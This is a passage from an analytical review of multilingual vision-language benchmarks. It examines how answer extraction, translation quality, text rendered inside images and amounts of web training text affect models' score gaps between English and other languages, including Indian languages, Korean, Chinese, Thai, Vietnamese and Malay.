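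Unreadable replies also affect the comparison between languages. All eight models lost more on the Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada) than on the Indo-Aryan ones (Hindi, Bengali and Marathi). For Aya-Vision, the difference was 13.2 points, but it fell to 4.5 when unreadable replies were excluded.

Unreadable replies can reverse a conclusion about model size. When they are counted as wrong, the average loss is smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-32B (15.5 points) than for the 7B version (20.8). Among readable replies only, the larger model loses more (21.4 points against 16.9). The program couldn't read 21.3% of the larger model's English replies, compared with 6.6% of the smaller model's. The MathVista fault also adds at least 5.7 points to the larger model's 15.5-point loss, so these results don't show whether size helps.

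A better remedy is to have a person or a capable language model read the replies that the program can't. *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to do this on a benchmark of 3,217 multiple-choice questions about images. The matching program failed on 35% of the replies from VisualGLM-6B, an early open model. Having GPT-4 read the unmatched replies raised VisualGLM-6B's measured accuracy from 39.9% to 63.1% and GPT-4V's from 81.5% to 85.1%. In a sample of about 420 unmatched replies, GPT-4 picked the same option as human readers 91.5% of the time.

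### Removing the image and asking for reasoning

Swastik R ran two further experiments on Qwen2.5-VL-7B only. One removed the image, and the other replaced the usual instruction with a translated "Think step by step, then answer". The table shows the change in accuracy in points. The "readable" columns cover only readable replies and are calculated from the published scores and failure rates.

| Language | No image: all replies | No image: readable | Step by step: all replies | Step by step: readable |
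|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −15.5 | −7.3 | −1.8 | −5.2 |
| Hindi | −8.2 | −3.8 | −9.2 | −5.5 |
| Bengali | −8.2 | −7.7 | −14.4 | −13.4 |
| Marathi | −4.9 | −6.7 | +3.3 | +2.3 |
| Tamil | −9.7 | −11.2 | +1.0 | −1.4 |
| Telugu | −6.2 | −6.4 | −4.1 | −4.9 |
| Kannada | −6.9 | −7.4 | −11.4 | −7.7 |

Across all replies, removing the image lowered the score by 15.5 points in English but by only 4.9 to 9.7 in the Indian languages. Among readable replies, the English drop was 7.3 points, in the middle of the Indian-language range. The gap across all replies therefore may not mean that the model uses the image less when it struggles with the text.

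Most of the extra English loss came from refusals and other replies without an answer. Without the image, 26.2% of English replies contained a phrase such as "cannot" or "I don't", and the share of unreadable replies rose from 6.6% to 24.8%. Declining to answer is sensible when the image is missing, but it scores zero. The refusal check only recognised English phrases, so there is no matching figure for the other languages.

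The step-by-step instruction lowered the Bengali score by 14.4 points, and the share of Bengali replies that the program could not read rose from 20.4% to 33.8%. If accuracy among readable replies had stayed at 41.1%, the extra unreadable replies would have lowered the score by about 5.5 points. The other 8.9 points come from lower accuracy among the readable replies.

The step-by-step instruction lowered accuracy among readable English replies by 5.2 points, but the overall English score barely changed because the instruction also cut unreadable replies from 6.6% to 0.5%. Among readable replies, Hindi and Telugu lost about as much accuracy as English, and only Bengali and Kannada clearly lost more.

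The program may misread even a "readable" reply. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the first standalone letter from A to D, so a reply that rules out option A before answering C would count as A. This mistake is more likely in longer replies and could explain part of the apparent harm from step-by-step reasoning. A simple way to test this would be to require the final answer in a fixed format on the last line.

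### Faulty and awkward translations

The unedited translations contain some serious errors. In Hindi, "What is the mean of the numbers?" became a question about their *meaning*. A Bengali question asks for the length of a circle instead of an arc. One Tamil geometry problem gives the ratio of two lengths but leaves out the question itself. In all six languages, an error in handling units split the word "Yes" before translation, and in some Hindi items the option became "you s".

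Translation can also make it harder to match a question to its picture. Some Hindi questions spell out the line label KL as "ke. el." in Hindi script, although the diagram still has the Latin letters.

Automatic checks flagged about 24% of the items in each language for changed numbers, lost notation or damaged options. A language model then reviewed 300 translated questions, 50 per language, but not their answer options. It found a major error or omission in 19% of the questions and a minor problem in another 30%, such as overly literal phrasing, non-standard terms or leftover fragments. Native speakers haven't yet confirmed these judgements.

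A simpler check in the audit missed serious faults. It compared the characters in each translation, regardless of their order, with those in a second translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One Telugu translation left out the question and ended in 139 dollar signs, yet it scored 0.78 out of 1, close to the Telugu average of 0.80.

The review found major errors in 46.7% of the MMMU samples, 22.6% of the MathVista samples and 4.9% of the ScienceQA samples. Yet five of the eight models lost more points on ScienceQA than on MMMU, which suggests that these errors weren't the main cause of the losses. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models may get fewer of the harder MMMU questions right in English and so have less to lose. But six models lost between 16 and 38 points on ScienceQA, and if only about 5% of its questions have major errors, those errors can't account for losses that large.

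Awkward wording is harder to rule out, since it is more common and nobody has measured how much it lowers scores. Gemma's results are again the best evidence that it isn't the main cause. Gemma scored 2.7 points higher on ScienceQA in the Indian languages than in English using the same translations as the other models, so the translations must be clear enough for a model that works well in these languages. Weaker models may still get questions wrong because of phrasing that a stronger model can handle. Swastik R has published a list of 693 items without automatic flags and a plan for native speakers to correct a sample. Rescoring the models on the corrected questions would show how much the wording matters.

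### A Korean exam too new to memorise

Public English benchmarks may also give English an unfair advantage. MathVista, ScienceQA and MMMU have been online for years, and a model may have seen some of the English questions and answers in training. It is much less likely to have seen the Kannada translations, so part of an English–Kannada gap could come from memorization.

The South Korean university entrance exam of November 2025 (called the "2026" exam after the year of admission) largely avoids this problem. For *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025) transcribed all 46 mathematics questions within two hours of their release. They tested 24 models that were available before the exam.

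The questions stayed in Korean, and only the instructions changed language. The Korean instructions asked the model to understand the problem in Korean and then solve it, while the English ones asked it to translate the problem into English first, so the experiment changed the suggested method as well as the prompt language. Models received each question as text without its figure, as a picture of the whole question, or as text with the figure attached. Ten of the 24 models could only take text.

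| Input | Models | Better with English instructions | Better with Korean | Tied | Average advantage of English (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 24 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Picture of the question | 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Text with figure | 14 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.9 |

Pyeon and colleagues see a clear advantage for English instructions, but these results don't support that. English won 24 comparisons and Korean won 20. The average advantage is also smaller than a single question, which is worth 2.2 points. (They describe the scores as weighted by the marks for each question, but every score in their full table of models and conditions matches a whole number of correct answers out of 46.)

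Some individual differences are much larger. With text input, MiniMax M2 got 45 of the 46 questions right with English instructions and 38 with Korean ones, while Magistral Medium got 5 more right with Korean instructions than with English ones. For a model that gets about 85% right, the unpaired margin of error on 46 questions is about 15 percentage points, or 7 questions. With 52 comparisons, one or two differences of that size could easily arise by chance.

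Showing the questions as pictures instead of text had a larger effect. With Korean instructions, Grok 4 scored 97.8% on text and 52.2% on pictures of the same questions, while Llama 4 Maverick's score rose from 21.7% to 43.5%. A picture seems unlikely to make a mathematics question easier to read, so Llama 4 Maverick's text score may reflect a problem with the answer format, because the program only accepted answers inside a special marker on the last line.

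The best models scored too high to show much of a language effect, with GPT-5 Codex getting at least 45 questions right in every condition. The exam also can't show whether Korean questions are harder for models than English ones. To test that, researchers would have to translate a new exam as soon as it came out and give models both versions.

### English and Chinese, translated in both directions

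MMBench allows a direct comparison between English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 translate its questions and options into Chinese, leaving proper nouns, symbols and code unchanged, and people checked the results. To reduce lucky guesses, Liu and colleagues asked each question several times, changing the order of the options each time. A model got credit only if it was right every time.

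Most of the early models scored lower in Chinese, but the gap was at most 2 points for models with at least 70% accuracy. More recent scores are similar. *CoT4Det* (2025), a paper on training models to locate objects in images, lists these results for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

| Model | English | Chinese | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 81.7 | 81.2 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 83.0 | 80.5 | 2.5 |
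| InternVL2.5-8B | 84.6 | 82.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.5 | 83.4 | 0.1 |
| CoT4Det-7B | 81.9 | 80.7 | 1.2 |

If these scores come from MMBench's test set of about 1,900 questions, the unpaired margin of error is around 2.4 points, so most of the gaps could be due to chance.

Two of these models were also tested in Indian languages, where their scores fell much further, by an average of 20.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 20.4 for InternVL2.5-8B. Both come from Chinese developers, so they probably had much more training in Chinese than in Kannada or Bengali. But MMBench also has human-checked translations, different questions and a better way of reading replies, so comparing the two tests can't show how much of the difference is due to language.

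The gap between English and Chinese scores can be larger for smaller models. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024) used a version of MMBench that GPT-4 had translated into several languages. InternVL2.5-1B fell from 72.5% in English to 64.7% in Chinese, while Qwen2-VL-2B fell only from 72.1% to 71.1%. In Turkish, InternVL2.5-1B scored 37.8% and Qwen2-VL-2B scored 54.4%. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for a similar version translated by GPT-4.1-mini. SmolVLM2, with 2.2 billion parameters, scored 50.3% in Chinese and 28.2% in Korean, while LFM2-VL-3B scored about 74% in both.

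Because MMBench's questions were originally in English, any damage from translation counts against Chinese. A test translated from Chinese into English has the opposite bias. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CFBenchmark-MM*, built one from 2,339 charts and tables in Chinese financial reports. GPT-4 wrote 9,356 questions in Chinese about them, and people checked that the charts contained the answers. For three models, GPT-4 also translated the instructions, questions and answers into English. These are the average scores over the five types of question:

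| Model | Chinese | English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 46.7 | 46.5 | −0.2 |
| InternLM-XComposer2-4KHD-7B | 39.7 | 39.0 | −0.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 38.5 | 40.4 | +1.9 |

GPT-4V scored at most 2 points higher in English on MMBench, where English was the original language, and 0.2 points higher in Chinese here, where Chinese was the original. Neither translation faults nor the language itself seems to have affected its scores much. LLaVA-NeXT did better in English on all five types of question, even though English was the translation. This makes it more likely that the model is weaker in Chinese, although the effect is small.

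Li and colleagues conclude that language doesn't significantly affect the difficulty of the questions. Their results support this for GPT-4V and InternLM in English and Chinese, two languages with plenty of training text, but don't show whether it holds for languages such as Malay or Telugu. The charts also stayed in Chinese, so a model given an English question still had to connect it with Chinese labels. This could have cancelled out some of the benefit of English.

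### Why MMMU and CMMMU are not a translated pair

The English MMMU and the Chinese CMMMU contain different questions. In *CMMMU*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024) followed MMMU's method and also covered 30 subjects, but they collected 12,012 questions from Chinese college exams, quizzes and textbooks instead of translating MMMU's.

GPT-4V scored 43.7% on CMMMU's test set. As with MMLU and MalayMMLU, the difference between this and its MMMU score doesn't isolate the effect of language. The question formats also differ. About a quarter of CMMMU's questions are fill-in-the-blank and a tenth are true-or-false, a type MMMU doesn't have. GPT-4V's accuracy also ranged from 36.3% in business to 61.0% in art and design, so a different balance of subjects could change its overall score by several points.

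Question selection also affects scores. CMMMU excludes every question that four text-only models could all answer without the image, which makes it a better test of vision but also harder.

The team also compared models within each benchmark, which is a more careful comparison. Yi-VL-34B, an open model from the Chinese company 01.AI, trailed GPT-4V by 7 points on CMMMU and by 11 on MMMU. They conclude that open models are closer to the best closed ones in Chinese than in English. Comparing models on the same questions removes some of the effect of difficulty, but a harder test also pushes all scores towards the level of guessing, which narrows the gaps between models. Translating each benchmark into the other's language and testing the models on all four versions would separate the effect of language from that of the questions.

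*MME-RealWorld* (2024) combines translated questions with questions about new images. Four bilingual researchers translated questions into Chinese for images that mostly contain no English, such as traffic scenes and satellite photographs. For tables, diagrams and signs, the team collected new images with Chinese text, because Chinese questions about English-only images seemed a poor test of Chinese ability. Readers can measure a language gap from the translated questions but not from the overall score, which also includes questions about different images.

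## PM4Bench and VMMU: when the text is inside the image

Most of the tests so far supplied the question as text, even when it came with an image. Someone who photographs a form or shares a screenshot gives the model only an image, so it has to read the words before it can answer. In PM4Bench, a benchmark in ten languages, putting the text inside the image lowered average accuracy by about 12 points in Thai and Arabic, but by less than 3 points in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. In VMMU, a benchmark of Vietnamese exam pages, the closed models read the text well, and most of their wrong answers were not caused by misreading. Neither benchmark includes Malay, but the results suggest that accuracy should drop only slightly for Malay in the Latin alphabet.

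### An extra step before understanding

When text is inside an image, the model has to recognize the characters itself instead of receiving them exactly. In Vietnamese, accents distinguish *ma* ("ghost"), *má* ("cheek") and *mà* ("but"). In small type, an accent may be only two or three pixels high, and it can disappear if the software shrinks a large page to fit the model's input limit. An unusual font can also make letters harder to tell apart.

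A simple formula shows how this creates a language gap. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy when it receives the text directly, $s$ the share of questions it can read well enough in the image, and $g$ its accuracy from guessing on the rest:

$$\text{accuracy with text in the image} = s\,a + (1-s)\,g$$

Suppose a model understands English and Thai equally well, correctly answering 60% of the questions it can read in each language ($a = 60\%$) and 10% of those it has to guess. If it can read 95% of the English questions and 70% of the Thai ones, it scores 57.5% in English and 45% in Thai. The 12.5-point gap comes entirely from the difference in reading.

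### PM4Bench: the same questions in two forms

*Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents PM4Bench, which uses the same items in each language. Its largest task has 1,730 multiple-choice questions from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU with up to ten options per question. Two groups of native speakers translated each question. A language model then chose between their versions and a machine translation, and it picked a human version more than 99% of the time.

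Each question comes in two forms. In one, the model receives the text and pictures separately. In the other, it receives a single screenshot containing both, with the same layout in every language.

A second task, with 218 open-ended questions about several images, also has both forms. The other two tasks use only images. In one, the model has to click the right part of a web page. The other is a reading test with 100 images per language, each showing 20 lines of unrelated words that shrink from font size 40 to 2. The score is 40 minus the font size of the first line with a mistake, so higher is better.

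Gao and colleagues tested ten models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Doubao-Seed-1.6, Llama 4 Maverick, GLM-4.5V and four versions of Qwen3-VL. This table shows their average multiple-choice accuracy (in per cent) and average reading score. The changes are calculated before rounding.

| Language | Script | Text separate | Text in image | Change | Reading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 65.3 | 65.0 | −0.3 | 29.2 |
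| Chinese | Chinese | 63.4 | 61.8 | −1.6 | 19.9 |
| Czech | Latin | 62.8 | 61.2 | −1.7 | 14.8 |
| Vietnamese | Latin | 62.3 | 59.9 | −2.5 | 12.0 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 62.0 | 59.2 | −2.8 | 16.9 |
| Hungarian | Latin | 63.2 | 60.4 | −2.8 | 13.4 |
| Serbian | Cyrillic | 61.0 | 57.6 | −3.4 | 9.5 |
| Korean | Korean | 61.6 | 56.8 | −4.8 | 10.0 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 61.0 | 49.2 | −11.8 | 4.4 |
| Thai | Thai | 61.1 | 48.6 | −12.4 | 1.8 |

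When the text was separate from the image, scores in every language were within about 4 points of English. When the text was in the image, the gap between English and Thai grew from 4.3 to 16.3 points, while the gap between English and Chinese grew only from 1.9 to 3.2.

The averages hide large differences between models. In Thai, GLM-4.5V fell from 52.2% to 25.9% and Doubao from 59.1% to 34.1%, while Gemini lost only 2.5 points and GPT-5-mini gained 1. On the open-ended task, also in Thai, Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 53.2 to 25.3 out of 100, while GPT-5 rose from 52.6 to 55.3.

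The visual complexity of a script doesn't explain the pattern. Gao and colleagues cite a measure that compares the length of a character's outline with its area. Chinese characters average 29.5, compared with 14.9 for Thai, 8.8 for Arabic and 6.9 for English, yet Chinese lost less than any language except English. Arabic is only slightly more complex than Russian (7.5) but lost four times as much.

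The clicking task also shows that a low score on an image test doesn't always mean the model can't read the text. GPT-5 clicked in the right place only 11% of the time. When Gao and colleagues asked it to name the right button instead, it succeeded 94% of the time, so it could read the page but not give accurate coordinates.

### Does poor reading cause the gap?

Gao and colleagues conclude that OCR is a key bottleneck behind the score differences between languages, based on three kinds of evidence that vary widely in strength.

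The first is a correlation. For most models, the languages with higher reading scores also had higher accuracy when the text was in the image. But a model trained on more text in a language would probably both read and understand it better, so this correlation could arise even if reading had no effect on the answers. Ten languages are also very few for a correlation.

The change in score between the two forms is better to compare with the reading score, because the form with separate text already accounts for how well a model understands each language. The last two columns of the table above have a correlation of 0.83. When the text moved into the image, scores tended to fall more for languages that the models read badly.

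The reading score still poorly predicts how an individual model will do. GPT-5-mini scored 1.9 in Thai, meaning it usually made a mistake in the first or second line, where the text is largest. Yet its score on Thai exam questions did not drop when the questions were placed inside images. The reading test requires models to copy unrelated words perfectly, whereas the context of an exam question can help them work out a word they have partly misread.

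The second piece of evidence is an experiment in which Gao and colleagues gave five models the same screenshots along with the correct text. If reading was the problem, this should restore the lost accuracy and bring the scores for different languages closer together. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of a model's scores across the ten languages, as a percentage of its average score. In the last column, the published changes in spread are taken to be percentage points, as the definition of the measure suggests.

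| Model | Accuracy: separate | In image | In image, text added | Spread: separate | In image | In image, text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.24 | 78.45 | 80.45 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 72.89 | 69.03 | 71.10 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.78 | 69.13 | 70.71 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 65.04 | 61.53 | 66.97 | 2.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 38.55 | 34.88 | 41.75 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 4.2 |

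Four of the five models recovered all the accuracy they had lost, and GPT-5 recovered about half. The spread returned to roughly what it was with separate text. This is good evidence that difficulty reading text in the image causes most of the extra gap. It doesn't show whether a model misread individual letters or failed to find the right text on the page, because adding the text solves both problems.

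The third piece of evidence is a training experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B, and it is much less convincing. Gao and colleagues rewarded the model for transcribing synthetic images correctly and for keeping its written reasoning within a reasonable length. They also tried each reward alone:

| Training | Reading score | Accuracy, text in image | Accuracy, text separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.53 | 34.88 | 38.55 |
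| Transcription reward only | 8.13 | 26.67 | 38.89 |
| Length reward only | 2.35 | 36.81 | 42.05 |
| Both rewards | 8.17 | 40.84 | 46.82 |

Gao and colleagues take the improvement with both rewards to confirm that OCR drives the gaps. But accuracy rose more when the text was separate (8.3 points) than when it was in the image (6.0 points), although a model with separate text has much less to read from the image. Better reading therefore can't be the main reason for the larger gain. The transcription reward alone raised the reading score just as much, but accuracy with text in the image fell by 8 points because the model cut its reasoning short.

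### VMMU: reading the page and still getting it wrong

*VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnamese sources. The questions in five subjects (mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and geography) come from the national school-leaving exam, and the rest are driving-test and IQ questions. Each question is a single page image containing the text, the answer options and a visual, such as a diagram, map, table or photograph. About 93% of the questions require the visual to answer.

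Ten open models averaged 37.4%, against 25.9% for guessing. Three closed models that answered without extended reasoning averaged 57.8%, and four that reasoned first averaged 78.3%. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 86.3%. (Dang and colleagues compare these scores with a student average of 66.5%, but that figure covers only the five school subjects and comes from results on the whole exam, including questions without pictures.)

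To find out whether reading was the problem, they had the models transcribe 210 of the pages. They also reran the full test with the question and options as text, next to a cropped picture of the diagram. The character error rate in this table is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters per 100 characters of correct text, so it can exceed 100.

| Model | Character error rate | Accuracy, page image | Accuracy, text separate |
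|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6.0 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| o3 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 76.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 10.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 51.6 | 61.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.2 | 50.6 | 64.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 217.9 | 49.1 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.2 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.8 | 38.4 | 52.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 9.1 | 37.8 | 55.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 19.4 | 31.9 | 45.8 |

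Dang and colleagues conclude that OCR is a major bottleneck for the open models but not for the closed ones. The closed models read much better on average, but the difference between the two groups is less clear than the paper suggests. Gemini 2.5 Flash made more character errors than Mistral Medium but scored almost twice as high on the questions. Llama 4 Scout's transcriptions were useless, yet it answered 49% of the questions correctly, so it must have read more of the pages than its transcriptions suggest.

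The last column, where the text is supplied separately, is more informative. The three closed models without extended reasoning still got a third of the questions wrong, and the six open models in the table got about half wrong. So most errors in both groups remain even when the models don't have to read the question from the image. Supplying the text separately raised every model's score, by 8 points on average. Some of that gain may come from the cropped picture, which shows the model where to look and may also show the diagram at a larger size.

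Failures in answer extraction explain little of this. The scoring program found an answer in 99% of the closed models' replies and 95% of the open models'. For Llama 4 Maverick the figure was only 77%, so its low score on the page images is partly due to replies in which the program found no answer.

To examine the remaining errors, Dang and colleagues removed the pictures and compared the answers. Average accuracy for five closed models fell by 21 points to 51.5%, still far above guessing. Of the wrong answers models gave with the picture present, 42% were the same answers they had given without it. They interpret this as models relying on learned expectations instead of the image.

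That is plausible, but some matches would happen anyway. If the model picked randomly among four options without the picture, it would match the wrong answer about 25% of the time. A model that lacks the relevant chemistry knowledge could also make the same mistake with and without the diagram, even if it used the diagram.

VMMU also includes a small comparison with English, which translated both the text and the picture labels of the 210 questions. Five closed models averaged 78.1% accuracy in Vietnamese and 75.6% in English. VMMU describes the loss from translation as consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4 improved by 2 points, and the unpaired margin of error for one model is about 8 points. These models show no sign of a disadvantage in Vietnamese once they have the text.

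### How the two findings fit together

Gao and colleagues compare languages, while Dang and colleagues look at all the errors in one language. Reading errors can account for most of the extra difference between languages but only a small share of the total errors. Adding the correct text to PM4Bench's screenshots nearly removed the extra difference for Qwen3-VL-235B, but the model still got a third of the questions wrong.

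PM4Bench and VMMU also agree on Vietnamese, the only language in both. In PM4Bench, Vietnamese scores fell by an average of 2.5 points when the text moved into the image, and only three of the ten models lost more than the unpaired margin of about 3.3 points. Dang and colleagues might well have found that reading mattered much more if they had used Thai pages. In *ThaiOCRBench* (Nonesung, Jaknamon and colleagues, 2025), open models trailed closed ones on 2,808 Thai items, with some of their steepest drops in detailed text recognition and handwriting.

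The effect also depends on the model. Llama 4 Maverick lost 7 points in Vietnamese when PM4Bench put the text in the image, and gained 14 when VMMU separated the text from the image. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost less than 2 points in Vietnamese on PM4Bench. The test format can also reverse the effect. On the Korean exam, Maverick did better with pictures of the questions than with text.

### Photographs and charts

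Screenshots and exam pages have clean, straight text, whereas MTVQA tests text in photographs and documents. It has 6,778 question-answer pairs in nine languages, including Vietnamese, Thai and Arabic but not English, Chinese or Malay. People wrote the pairs by hand, which avoids errors from automatic reading and translation, according to *SEA-Vision* (Yue, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on MTVQA. It scored 48.3% in French, 44.8% in Vietnamese, 28.6% in Thai, 20.1% in Arabic and 17.6% in Russian. These scores don't measure a language gap, because the questions differ between languages. The low Russian score is a reason for caution, because putting the text in the image on PM4Bench lowered the same model's score much more in Thai than in Russian.

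The MTVQA results are another reason to doubt the training experiment. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained with both rewards improved by 11 points in Arabic on CC-OCR, a separate transcription test, but by only 0.4 points on MTVQA's Arabic questions.

Newer models still have some trouble when only the image changes language. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) redrew 128 charts and tables in 24 languages and asked about them in English. All 25 models scored lower on average when the labels were not in English. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 86.7% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 82.8% to 81.3%.

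This effect involves more than reading, because a model also has to connect an English word in the question with a translated label. But on questions whose answers needed no translation, GPT-6 Astra still lost 3 points and MiniMax-M3 lost 11. Some of the loss could also come from the translations, because the two people who checked all the languages were native Chinese speakers proficient in English who used translation tools for the other languages.

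### What to expect in Malay

Malay in the Latin alphabet should be one of the easier languages for models to read in an image. When PM4Bench put the text in the image, scores fell by 0.3 points in English and by between 1.7 and 2.8 points in Czech, Hungarian and Vietnamese, the other languages it tests that use Latin letters. Those three rely heavily on accents, which Malay hardly uses, so the drop in Malay may be closer to the one in English.

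Russian scored higher than all three of these languages on PM4Bench's reading test, which suggests that knowing the words helps a model to read them, as well as knowing the letters. Knowledge of Indonesian might also lead a model to misread Malay, for example by transcribing the *Jumaat* on a shop sign as *Jumat*. That would count as a transcription error but would rarely change the answer to a question.

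MInfoVisQA includes Indonesian. When the chart, question and answer were all in Indonesian, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 80.5% and Kimi K3 81.2%. These scores are 2 to 5 points below the models' English scores, a difference of three to six questions out of 128, which could easily be chance.

Malay is one of 11 languages in SEA-Vision. Yue and colleagues collected 15,234 document pages for models to transcribe and 7,496 questions about text in images. For the questions, they replaced the text in each image with a translation in a matching font, so that the image and the question were in the same language. They report much lower accuracy on low-resource Southeast Asian scripts, but that description fits Khmer, Lao and Burmese better than Malay. Their method may also favour English and Chinese, because they kept only questions that a model answered consistently in those two languages.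 This could remove questions that are hard to read in English or Chinese but not in Malay.

Malay in Jawi, the Arabic-based script, is probably much harder. Arabic scores fell by almost 12 points in PM4Bench when the text was put inside the image, and models have probably seen far less Jawi than Arabic.

Malay is unusually useful for testing how reading text in images affects scores because it is written in both Latin letters and Jawi. Researchers could give a model the same questions in each script, both as images and as text. The vocabulary and grammar would stay the same, and the text results would show how much of any difference between the scripts comes from knowing less Jawi and how much from failing to read it in an image.

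## Which languages lose most, and whether training data explains it

Languages with little text on the web tend to lose the most. On a caption-matching test in 14 languages, 12 models scored on average 25 points lower in Azerbaijani than in English, but only 2 points lower in Russian. The amount of web text in a language predicts these losses somewhat better than the language's grammatical similarity to English does. However, one model scored almost as well in Azerbaijani as in English, so having little web text doesn't always lead to a large gap.

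### Captions that differ by one word

In several earlier tests, part of the gap came from replies the scoring program couldn't read. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) used a simpler task in which models match captions to pictures.

The test consists of *minimal pairs*. Each has two pictures that differ in one detail and two captions that differ in the matching word. In one pair, the first picture is a photograph with the caption "A man is feeding an elephant over a fence". The second is the same photograph with the elephant replaced by a giraffe using image-editing software, and its caption is "A man is feeding a giraffe over a fence". A model that detects only a man, an animal and a fence can't tell which caption belongs to which picture.

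Manea and colleagues took 953 pairs of captioned pictures from an existing English test. Speakers of 13 other languages, which do not include Malay or Chinese, corrected machine translations of the captions. For each pair, the model chooses a caption for each picture and a picture for each caption. *Strict accuracy* is the share of pairs for which it gets all four choices right.

Five of the 12 models are generative. They receive the options in an English prompt and reply "left" or "right", and they have to answer correctly with the options in both orders. The other seven are *dual encoders*, which are common in image search. A dual encoder turns the picture and the caption separately into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. It doesn't write a reply, so answer extraction can't cause a gap in its scores.

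Dual encoders and generative models get different scores by guessing. A dual encoder with random similarities would get all four choices right one time in six, while a generative model would get all eight of its guesses right one time in 256. Comparing one model's scores across languages is therefore safer than comparing the two types of model with each other.

| Language | Web text (GB) | Similarity to English | Average accuracy of 12 models (%) | MEXMA-SigLIP2 (%) |
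|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | – | 61.7 | 67.8 |
| Russian | 6,400 | 0.503 | 59.9 | 67.9 |
| German | 1,655 | 0.597 | 58.1 | 68.7 |
| Italian | 794 | 0.524 | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| Ukrainian | 274 | 0.541 | 57.1 | 67.4 |
| Greek | 238 | 0.500 | 56.7 | 65.4 |
| Vietnamese | 343 | 0.525 | 55.9 | 65.4 |
| Arabic | 315 | 0.432 | 55.4 | 65.3 |
| Romanian | 200 | 0.537 | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 130 | 0.513 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
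| Czech | 222 | 0.436 | 52.7 | 66.8 |
| Slovak | 92 | 0.436 | 50.8 | 67.1 |
| Japanese | 1,650 | 0.421 | 50.0 | 64.2 |
| Azerbaijani | 29 | 0.451 | 36.4 | 65.7 |

### Web text or similarity to English?

A model may do badly in Azerbaijani because it has seen little Azerbaijani, or because it learns most things in English and carries them over best to languages with similar grammar. To compare these explanations, Manea and colleagues ranked the languages by each model's accuracy, by the amount of text in a large web collection called FineWeb2, and by similarity to English in a database of language features. They then measured how well the rankings agreed using a correlation, where 1 means that two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated.

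Averaged over the models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.56 with the amount of web text in a language, 0.46 with the language's similarity to English, and 0.37 with its number of native speakers. Manea and colleagues conclude that the volume of training data matters more than similarity, but they don't test whether the difference between 0.56 and 0.46 could be due to chance.

With so few languages, a single one can change the result. Across the 13 non-English languages in the table, average accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.69 with web text and 0.63 with similarity. If only Azerbaijani is removed, both correlations are 0.61. If only Japanese is removed, they are 0.92 for web text and 0.56 for similarity.

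Azerbaijani is the best example of the amount of web text mattering more than similarity to English. By this measure it is more similar to English than Japanese, Arabic, Czech or Slovak are, but it has the least web text and by far the lowest accuracy.

Japanese has a low average despite having a lot of web text, mainly because four encoders from one family, SigLIP2, score between 45% and 51% in Japanese and around 70% in English. Qwen 3 VL 8B, a generative model, scores 68.6% in Japanese, less than 4 points below its English score. The low Japanese average therefore looks like a weakness of one model family, which makes the case for web text as an explanation stronger than the overall correlations suggest.

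Even so, training methods can make a large difference. The SigLIP2 encoders lose 28 to 38 points in Azerbaijani. The largest has five times as many parameters as the smallest but still loses 30. MEXMA-SigLIP2, which combines a SigLIP image encoder with a different text encoder trained on 80 languages, loses only 2. It was tested on the same captions, so poor translation can't be the main reason for the other models' losses.

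Training on a related language may also help. Aya Vision's training data included Czech but not Slovak or Azerbaijani. It scored 29.6% in Czech, 22.5% in Slovak and 12.5% in Azerbaijani. Czech and Slovak are very similar, so training on Czech probably helped the model in Slovak, as training on Indonesian may help other models in Malay.

### A preference for English captions

Manea and colleagues also showed models a picture with two captions, one correct and one wrong, each in a different language. If the language made no difference, a model would wrongly choose English over Azerbaijani about as often as the reverse. Averaged over the models, errors in favour of English outnumbered errors in favour of Azerbaijani by 24 per 100 pairs. The difference was 15 for Slovak, 13 for Czech and between 5 and 9 for the other languages.

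Weak comprehension could produce the same pattern. The English caption has only one wrong word, so it still describes most of the picture correctly. A model that understands the English sentence well and the Azerbaijani one poorly could reasonably rate the English one as a better match.

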